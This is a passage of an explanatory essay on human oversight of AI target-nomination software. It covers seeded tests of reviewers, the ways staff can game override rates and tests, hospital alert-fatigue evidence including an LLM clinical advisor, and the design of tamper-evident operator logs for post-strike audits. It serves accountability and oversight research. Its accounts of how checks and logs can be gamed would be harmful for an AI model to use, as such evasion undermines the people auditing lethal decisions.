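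5. Testers keep seeds out of the queue for attacks in progress, where a fake launcher could take attention from a real one. They can test those reviewers in exercises.

A force that can't guarantee the first two safeguards should run the test on a copy of the system not connected to any weapon. The reviewers would then probably know they were being tested and take more care, so the result would show what they can do rather than what they usually do.

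Testing also takes up reviewing time, but the amount is modest given that it shows whether the other reviews achieve anything. In a cell with 5,000 nominations a day, adding test files equal to 3% of the queue would mean 150 more files a day, or five hours of work at two minutes each.

### When the rate becomes a target

A minimum override rate would not force reviewers to think, because they could meet it by rejecting nominations without examining them. If the minimum were 5%, reviewer B would pass easily. If only 1% of nominations were wrong, even the best reviewer would have to reject at least 40 correct nominations in every 1,000 to reach it, and some of those might be launchers that later fire. A commander could also meet the minimum by adding obviously wrong nominations to the queue, such as a lighthouse labelled as a rocket launcher, for reviewers to reject.

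This objection rules out setting a target for overrides, but the rate can still serve as a warning. If it suddenly falls from 9.5% to 5.9%, the force should run a seeded test to find out whether the software has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking.

Staff can game seeded tests too. They may learn to recognise the fake files, or reject anything odd to catch more seeds. Subtracting the false rejection rate from the detection rate removes the incentive to reject anything odd. Reviewer A then scores 50 − 5 = 45 points, while B scores zero, as does anyone who approves everything or rejects everything. Testers can make the fake files harder to recognise by continually replacing them. The TSA replaces images that nearly every screener catches, and reassesses those that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult.

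The temptation to cheat also depends on what happens to people with low scores. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. A targeting cell would learn more by first treating a low score as a possible sign of overload. If detection falls from 75% to 30% whenever the queue doubles, giving reviewers fewer files will probably help more than retraining them.

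## What hospital alerts teach and where the comparison fails

Hospitals have published far more override rates than armies have. Doctors dismiss most of the warnings their software gives about dangerous prescriptions. These findings do not apply directly to targeting cells, because a doctor overrides a medication alert by going ahead, while an operator overrides a target nomination by refusing to go ahead. Fatigue can therefore raise the override rate in a hospital and lower it in a targeting cell.

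### How a medication alert works

Suppose a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a chest infection.

1. The doctor selects the drug and the dose in the hospital's ordering software.
2. The software compares the order with the patient's record and a drug database. It looks for allergies, overdoses, duplicate orders and dangerous combinations of drugs.
3. The record lists a penicillin allergy, so a message interrupts the doctor before the order goes through. Messages about dangerous combinations often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*.
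4. The doctor accepts the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or overrides it and the order goes ahead. Some systems ask for a reason or a password first, while others let the doctor click the message away.

The doctor may be right to override the alert. Perhaps the patient took penicillin last year without trouble, and the recorded allergy was only an upset stomach.

Alert fatigue is the mental state of someone who has spent so much time and energy on alerts that they may ignore the important ones along with the rest. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Van der Sijs (2009) recalls that she became interested in the problem when doctors at a Rotterdam hospital, where she was in charge of the ordering software, admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them.

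### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and three colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts across nine studies, with a few exceptions. In one hospital, for example, doctors overrode only 27% of the alerts about serious overdoses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies.

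Override rates don't seem to have fallen much since. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that rates can still exceed 90%.

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are tired or careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that an override may also reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. To separate good overrides from bad ones, researchers have experts check a sample against the patients' records.

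Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied overrides at a large teaching hospital. Staff overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug combinations and duplicate drugs. Across all the alert types studied, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share ranged from 98% for duplicate drugs and 96.5% for allergies to 26% for the patient's age and 2% for kidney function. A doctor who gets into the habit of dismissing duplicate-drug alerts will therefore nearly always be wrong to do the same with kidney alerts. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site about patient safety, cautions in its 2019 summary that the study covered a single hospital with old software built in-house.

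Other studies show how poor the alerts can be. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 7.3% of 382 alerts, drawn from 20 kinds that doctors frequently overrode, were clinically relevant. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, experts judged 68% of overrides appropriate even among the doctors with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices.

Most overrides also do no visible harm. In three studies that van der Sijs reviewed, patients suffered adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. In two of these studies, researchers also assessed whether the harm was preventable. They found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

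### What makes people stop heeding alerts

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible explanations for alert fatigue, that people have too many uninformative alerts to sort through and that they get used to an alert over time. They used data on 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City, who had received about 1.3 million clinical reminders (such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine) and 326,000 drug alerts.

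The results favoured the first explanation. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. These are relative reductions, so clinicians who accept 20% of reminders when they get three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for a further fall.

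Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians generally tired of new reminders over the months, and no effect from the number of patients a clinician saw. Workload may still matter in a targeting cell, because the number of patients per year is a poor measure of time pressure on a particular afternoon. The study compared clinicians as they normally worked, so it can't prove that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance.

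Clinicians overrode repeated alerts especially often. When a drug alert that a clinician had overridden came back for the same patient within the year, the clinician overrode it again 99.9% of the time. This may be reasonable, since the clinician had already considered the risk once.

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* that prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for the others. But a doctor who never changes the order will see the alert again at the next renewal, so frequent overriding could also cause the extra alerts.

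### Stop and go

Tired doctors and tired targeting officers both tend to choose the action that lets work continue. Doctors do this by dismissing the alert, because accepting it means finding another drug, while officers usually do it by approving the nomination.

| Situation | If the person does nothing | Easy action | Typical failure | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication alert | The order waits | Dismiss the alert | Dismissing a justified alert | The patient |
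| Target nomination that needs approval | No attack | Approve | Approving a wrong nomination | People at the target |
| Weapon that a supervisor can veto | The attack goes ahead | Do nothing | Failing to stop a wrong engagement | Whoever the weapon hits |
| Warning that a clinic stands near a target | No attack | Dismiss the warning | Dismissing a justified warning | People in the clinic |

The last row shows that the hospital findings can apply directly to part of a targeting system. If the software adds a warning to every tenth file because of an outdated map, reviewers may well learn to click the warnings away, as doctors do.

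The same officer can thus have a very low override rate for nominations and a very high one for warnings. An officer who receives 1,000 nominations, 100 of them with a warning, and always clicks whatever advances the nomination will override none of the nominations and all of the warnings. If headquarters counts both as machine recommendations, it will find 100 overrides in 1,100 recommendations, or about 9%, and may conclude that the officer thinks independently.

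The two failures also differ in whose decision takes effect. A doctor chooses a drug before the alert appears. If fatigue leads doctors to ignore every alert, patients lose a check on that choice but still get what a trained person prescribed, much as they did before the hospital bought the software. If fatigue leads reviewers to approve every nomination, the army attacks targets that software selected and no person has judged.

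Medicine now has systems of both kinds, because language models can propose treatments as well as object to them. Sixteen clinics in Kenya have used two versions of one such system. In the first, clinicians could press a button to ask for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. The clinicians changed nothing in 62% of them. But 115 of the system's responses contained harmful recommendations, and the clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of those (58%). Some of these adoptions may have required no action, since 37 of the harmful responses left out an important diagnosis, and a clinician could follow such advice by leaving the notes unchanged. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

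The later version checked the notes automatically and showed a red alert when it classified them as wrong or harmful. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) that experts rated the advice in 92% of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

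So clinicians in the same clinics often adopted bad proposals from one version and often didn't follow good objections from the other. This fits the contrast between "go" and "stop", but the comparison wasn't controlled, because the versions, cases and experts' questions all differed.

### What hospitals can learn from their mistakes

A hospital can usually find out what happened to a patient. In the Kenyan trial of the red alerts, the researchers lost contact with only 90 of about 9,700 patients in the two weeks after their visits. They could therefore check whether the alerts helped patients, and they found no significant difference. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the system and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the system, but chance could explain it. The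 alerts did improve the clinicians' notes, so researchers who checked only the notes would have concluded that the alerts worked.

An army often lacks this information. The Israeli army reportedly stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants, and outsiders provided the toll of the Minab school strike. A strike can also destroy the evidence of whether the target was genuine.

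The news that does reach a targeting cell may be misleading, because the cell is more likely to hear about targets it wrongly rejected than ones it wrongly approved. Reviewers will probably find out if they reject a strike on a real rocket launcher and the launcher later fires on their own troops, but if they approve an attack on a farmer's water tanker, the tanker may be reported as a destroyed launcher. Reviewers who learn from such reports will conclude that they should approve more strikes.

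Hospitals also have no enemy who adapts to their software. Two drugs that are dangerous together this year will still be dangerous next year, so a database can improve steadily. An armed group can change its phones or disguise its launchers once it works out what the software detects. A detection rate from last year's tests may then be out of date, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

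Having better information doesn't mean hospitals will use it. Override rates have stayed high for two decades despite the records hospitals keep. But even without information from the target, an army could copy one of the researchers' methods and have independent experts judge a random sample of past approvals and rejections. The experts would have to consider what the reviewer could have known as well as what was true, and secrecy would limit who could serve.

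### Fewer alerts

The strongest evidence for any of the hospital remedies comes from intensive care, where staff override about 90% of alerts about drug combinations and 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for a Dutch trial in which intensive care units switched, in random order, to alerts suited to their patients. After switching, the units gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk combinations, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. This result is more convincing than a lower override rate because it measures what patients received.

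By comparison, when a children's hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%, as Ancker and colleagues note.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses machine learning to produce fewer alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that the new system generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old one, and that its alerts were five times more relevant and led to over eight times as many changes to prescriptions. The last figure is probably a rate per alert, because a total would mean that the old system changed at most one prescription for every 800 alerts.

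A higher acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that patients are safer, because the total number of changed prescriptions can still fall. For example, if an old system produced 10,000 alerts and doctors acted on 5% of them, they changed 500 prescriptions. If a new system produced 100 alerts and doctors acted on 40%, they would change only 40. Many of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, and the new system can also find errors that the old kind misses. In a study at two Boston hospitals, the existing software would not have produced 68% of the new system's alerts.

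Hospitals can't simply switch off the alerts that doctors often ignore. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues asked doctors and pharmacists about 24 such alerts and found it problematic to turn them off for the whole hospital, because doctors differed in their knowledge of drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients.

A targeting system could remove useless warnings in much the same way, with the same caution, because people can die when a warning is missing. Removing doubtful nominations would lead to fewer strikes, so the danger there is that a real launcher escapes. It would also give reviewers more time for each remaining file. However, although doctors ought to trust alerts more as they become more accurate, more accurate nominations may strengthen reviewers' automation bias and make them less likely to catch the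 remaining errors.

A repeated alert in a hospital mostly wastes time, but a wrong nomination that returns to a targeting cell after each rejection needs only one reviewer to approve it. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of approving it, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of five approves is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A rejected nomination should therefore come back only with new evidence, and the next reviewer should see why a colleague rejected it.

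### Tiers by severity

Many hospitals sort alerts by how dangerous the problem is. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues, in which doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software showed tiers and 34% where it didn't. The rate would also be 100% if the software didn't let doctors override the top tier, so the result may reflect that restriction more than better attention.

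Severity labels alone have worked less well. When van der Sijs added severity levels to the text of alerts in her hospital, doctors were better informed but overrode more of them. The top category also isn't very useful if it is full of false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers in another large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts, and that a single combination of blood thinners accounted for half of these alerts.

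A lock could also work for targeting decisions that are not urgent. If the map shows a school or clinic within the blast area, the software could block the approval until a second officer has examined a recent image. The tiers should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, not on the software's confidence. A lock works only if its data are right, so one based on the outdated official database would not have protected the school in Minab.

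### Reasons and second readers

Some hospitals require doctors to give a reason for each override, which may make them reconsider and gives pharmacists something to check, but the reasons are often poor. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011) summarises a study in which 53% of providers gave no clinical justification, although most of the overrides involved critical drug combinations.

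This hospital rule adds effort to the action that lets work continue, so the military equivalent is to require a reason for each approval. Copying the rule literally would mean requiring a reason for each rejection, which pushes reviewers towards approval. The reason for an approval should be a fact about the case, such as which image shows the launch tube, because reviewers could choose "target confirmed" from a menu without looking at anything.

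Pharmacists also provide a second check. In the hospital with the 38,409 alerts, they made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79% of those recommendations, which is about 25 corrections per 1,000 overrides reviewed. The same rate would be a great many corrections among approved strikes, even if it seems low for the time pharmacists spend.

A second reader in a targeting cell would need to see the original evidence and finish before the strike, whereas a pharmacist can sometimes still stop a drug after the first dose. Even then, the first reader might become less careful. Van der Sijs warns that doctors may override alerts because they trust the pharmacy to catch any mistake, even in hospitals where the pharmacy doesn't check every order. An army should therefore test both readers together.

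## What operator logs must record for an audit after a strike

Tests measure how well a targeting cell usually catches mistakes, but after a mistaken strike an investigator has to find out what happened to one particular nomination. The best source is an operator log, a time-stamped record of what appeared on a reviewer's screen, what the reviewer opened and decided, and the reason the reviewer gave.

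### What the log should contain

A log that lists only names, times and decisions would show that somebody approved the target. To judge the approval, an investigator also needs to know what the reviewer saw and what else the reviewer could have seen.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| What the screen displayed | What did the reviewer have in front of them before opening anything? |
| Sources the reviewer opened, and for how long | Did the reviewer look at any evidence besides the machine's label? |
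| Sources that were missing or still loading | Could the reviewer have looked? |
| The machine's label, score and version | What did the software recommend, and can anyone reproduce it? |
| Decision | Did the reviewer approve, reject or ask for more? |
| Reason | Which fact about the case did the reviewer rely on? |
| Queue length and time limit | How much time did the reviewer have, and who set the limit? |
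| Who authorised the strike, and what that person opened | Who else could have refused, and on what grounds? |

The log should store a copy of what the screen displayed, not just a link to the target file, because the file can change. If an analyst changes the label from "rocket launcher" to "water tanker" the day after the strike, an investigator who follows the link a month later will see the new label and may conclude that the reviewer ignored it. A list of everything the military knew could mislead in the same way. For the school in Minab, such a list would include the analyst's note from 2019, although The Decoder reports that the note never reached the commanders.

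The software's version matters because developers keep retraining their models, and a score of 0.91 may not mean the same thing in June as in May. With the right version and the original images, an investigator can run the software again to see whether it repeats the mistake. An article in War on the Rocks warns that if nobody can trace how an AI system nominates targets, a force can no longer learn from its errors. Rerunning the software won't fully explain a wrong label, but it can show, for example, that the label changes when someone crops out the trees.

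When supervision works by veto, the log must also record when the veto window opened and closed and which alert appeared on the screen, because a supervisor who lets an engagement go ahead may not touch the controls. These records could become important for US targeting too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The revision refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

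### A six-line log

This invented log continues the earlier example of the water tanker, which an aircraft destroys that afternoon. The file contains only drone images and a map of protected sites.

| Line | Time | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:00:00 | Head of the cell | Sets a limit of 60 seconds per nomination for the shift |
| 2 | 14:02:10 | System | Displays nomination 418 to reviewer 7: "rocket launcher", score 0.91, software version 4.2; 38 nominations waiting |
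| 3 | 14:02:14 | Reviewer 7 | Opens the map of protected sites and closes it after 6 seconds |
| 4 | 14:02:22 | Reviewer 7 | Requests the drone images, which finish loading at 14:07:22 |
| 5 | 14:02:31 | Reviewer 7 | Approves; reason chosen from a menu: "target confirmed" |
| 6 | 14:20:05 | Commander | Authorises the strike after 15 seconds on a one-page summary; the order is valid until 18:00 |

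Reviewer 7 approved the strike 21 seconds after the nomination appeared, before the images had loaded. The reviewer knew only the software's label and score for the vehicle, so the stated reason, "target confirmed", was untrue.

This proves that reviewer 7 did not check the vehicle's identity, but an approval is nominal only if it could not realistically have come out differently. Lines 1 and 4 show that the time limit ran out at 14:03:10, more than four minutes before the images arrived. A reviewer who used all 60 seconds would still have seen the same screen for a tanker as for a launcher, so the approval was nominal with respect to the vehicle's identity.

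To judge whether reviewer 7 should have rejected a file without images, the investigator would have to look at the rest of the shift's log. If other reviewers regularly rejected such files and the head of the cell accepted the rejections, reviewer 7 was careless. If everyone approved them, or the head of the cell reversed every rejection, the problem was the procedure.

The approval may have been more than nominal as a check of the vehicle's surroundings. Reviewer 7 might have noticed a clinic on the map in six seconds if one had been next to the vehicle. The investigator could check how reviewer 7 handled other files where the map did show a clinic.

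The commander had much more freedom. By 14:20:05, the images had been available for nearly 13 minutes, and the order would stay valid for more than three and a half hours. This log does not record the commander's queue. Unless it was also long, authorising the strike after 15 seconds on a summary was careless rather than nominal.

Without line 1 and the loading time in line 4, reviewer 7 would appear to have had ample time and not bothered to wait for the images. A log that covers only the reviewer's actions makes it easy to blame the reviewer for a limit that the head of the cell had set. Even the full log may be incomplete, since a colleague might have described the images aloud or the commander might have telephoned to demand a quick answer, so the investigator should also interview everyone involved.

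### How to make the log trustworthy

The computers that write the log need synchronised clocks. If the image server's clock ran five minutes slow, the log would put the end of loading at 14:02:22 instead of 14:07:22, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that reviewer 7 had nine seconds to look at the images. All the computers should take their time from a common source and record any difference from it.

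An investigator must also be able to tell whether anyone has altered the log, and chained hashes are a common way to do this. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and changing even one character of the record changes the code. In a chained log, each record includes the hash of the one before it. Anyone who changes an old record must therefore recalculate all the later hashes to keep the chain consistent, and the last hash will then not match a copy kept elsewhere.

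The copy must be kept where the people who run the log can't alter it. If the system sends the latest hash to an outside inspector every hour, someone could rewrite only the last hour's records unnoticed. Hashes don't prevent anyone from deleting the log or making a false entry, and Reviewer 7's "target confirmed" would pass every hash check.

How long to keep the log depends on how late questions can arise. The US military sent a letter of condolence for one death from a February 2024 strike almost a year later, and reporters were still asking about the strike in 2026. Shabibi notes that Maven's part in the 2019 raid at Barisha became public only in 2026. A log deleted after six months would have been useless in both cases.

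Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete the text of a log. If a cell handles 5,000 nominations a day and each one produces ten lines of about 1,000 characters each, the text takes up about 50 megabytes a day, or 18 gigabytes a year. The images take up far more space, but the force has to keep only one copy of each. It also has to keep the old versions of the software, or nobody will be able to reproduce the scores they produced.

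Finally, investigators outside the chain of command need access to the log, since a commander shouldn't decide who may examine the commander's own approvals. A right to investigate may not be enough, because officials could still withhold the log. When the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reviewed the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, policy officials refused to let the reviewers use the software that tracked the programme's progress or observe a meeting of its steering committee. The Joint Staff said it had verified the progress reports, but the inspector general could not check this in the software.

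### What the rules require

The US military adopted a principle in 2020 that its AI must be "traceable". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) repeats the principle, which requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, "including with transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". This is the current directive's text unless the revision that President Trump ordered has replaced it.

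The directive also requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Scharre (2023), who annotated the directive for a Washington think tank, notes that this clause was new in 2023 and links it to deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

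These rules are mainly about understanding the machine. A developer could arguably comply by thoroughly documenting the training data and the design, without recording which images a reviewer opened before a strike. Another passage in the directive comes close to requiring logs. It makes the Pentagon's director of operational testing responsible for standards on collecting data after a weapon enters service, but does not specify what data to collect.

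The directive covers only weapon systems, so its auditability clause doesn't seem to apply to Maven. The traceability principle applies to all of the department's AI, including Maven, but it is vaguer.

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, but it sets more specific logging duties for civilian systems. Article 12 requires systems for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as many in policing and recruitment, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

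The most detailed list applies to software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Its logs must include the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An army could adopt most of this list for software that identifies human targets. But the list doesn't include how long those who verified the result looked or which evidence they opened, so an approval like reviewer 7's could comply with it.

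None of these duties applies yet. An EU amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### A strike in Iraq that the military could not trace

On 2 February 2024 the United States bombed seven sites in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for an attack that killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). She also gave an assurance that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

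One of the strikes hit a parked car in western Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, investigated whether AI had played a part. A Central Command spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

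The second answer makes the first nearly worthless, because a military that can't tell whether AI contributed to a strike would find no indication of AI whether or not it was used. An expert quoted in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* said the claim raised "every red flag I can think of".

Someone may still have kept a log despite the statement. The spokesperson answered for the operation against the Islamic State, while Moore worked for the command above it, and the relevant record could be in a system the spokesperson couldn't search. But a record is of little use if the military can't find it when asked about a death it has acknowledged. It also can't support Moore's assurance, since a person who checked an AI result at every step must have known there was one.

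AI may have contributed to the strike but not to the mistake. Maven could have identified the car correctly, and a person could have overlooked al-Rawi beside it. A log of the software's label and the images on the reviewer's screen could help auditors distinguish such an oversight from a wrong label.

The public casualty figures don't help either. Airwars notes in its record of the strike that the US military admitted two civilian deaths in a December 2024 report but did not specify whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria. The hundreds of internal harm assessments that Airwars has read cover whether civilians were harmed, but not what technology helped select the target.

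More recent strikes may be easier to trace. In 2025, the head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said it had introduced a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If the label stays attached when a product moves into a target file, and the operator log records the label, a spokesperson could answer the question about AI in minutes.

### The inspector general's review

An operator log records what a reviewer did, but investigators also need to know which strikes harmed civilians so they can tell which logs to examine. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The plan included a shared platform where all commands would record incidents in a standard form. In May 2026, the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the Army had stopped funding the platform before its planned introduction on 1 October 2025.

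By September 2025 the steering committee had not met for nine months, and the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had lost many of its staff and leaders. An official from one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The inspector general concluded that the department might not comply with the civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires it to have.

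The loss of the platform may matter little, because user tests had found it unusable, with significant problems in managing data. The Army had completed only three of five planned test versions, though, so it might have fixed these problems later. Record-keeping had also been poor before the cuts. In 2021, the inspector general found that Central Command's casualty reviews might contain errors and omissions, and that the command could not show that the forces under it had followed policy.

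Another gap would have been easy to close. The plan called for minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions every assessment should answer, but the Joint Staff's instruction didn't include them. One question could be whether software had nominated the target and, if so, which version. The investigators of al-Rawi's death would then have had to look for the answer while memories were fresh.

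The Pentagon disputes the legal conclusion. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for a compliance plan because the department had appointed the official the law requires and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the official must also oversee a policy with uniform standards for recording data. This argument is stronger, because appointing an official does not ensure that data is recorded. A spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the department had not made final decisions about the programme and remained committed to meeting its legal obligations.

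The Intercept (2026) describes a later report confirming that work on a central collection of civilian-harm information stalled when the platform ended. Meanwhile, the centre developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that criticism of the cuts could lead to a partial restoration of the programme.

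### Objections to keeping logs

Armed forces have good reasons to keep such logs secret. An enemy who obtained one could learn which vehicles the software recognises and how to disguise them. Shabibi notes that even the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven supported remains classified. But armed forces can protect a log by restricting access to it, so secrecy is no reason to do without one, and the target files already contain similar secrets. Investigators with security clearance could read the full log and publish only totals, such as the share of approvals in which nobody had opened an image.

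The legal risk is harder to dismiss, because a prosecutor could use a log to show that a commander skipped a check, and officers who fear this may settle doubtful cases by telephone. But a log can also clear people. In the example above, it is reviewer 7's best evidence that the images arrived too late. A force could promise not to punish ordinary mistakes that a log reveals, while still prosecuting recklessness. Its software could also block any strike order without a complete log entry, except when troops are under attack, so that a telephone call alone would not be enough.

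Reviewers who know what the log records may open every source just to have it logged. Some will be easy to spot, such as those who open six sources in the same order for two seconds each, case after case. Others will leave each source open for longer but look away. Seeded errors are the best defence, because opening a file without reading it doesn't help a reviewer catch them. If a reviewer has a perfect-looking log but misses most of the seeded errors, the log is recording clicks rather than reading. Commanders should also not reward reviewers for the number of sources they open.

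Even an accurate log records only what people did, not what they thought. If the images were open for 40 seconds, reviewer 7 might have studied them or might have been thinking about something else. Investigators can ask, preferably within days. War on the Rocks cites the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. A log alone can't supply the assumptions, but investigators don't always need them. Reviewer 7 could not have been looking at the images at 14:02:31, because they weren't available until almost five minutes later.
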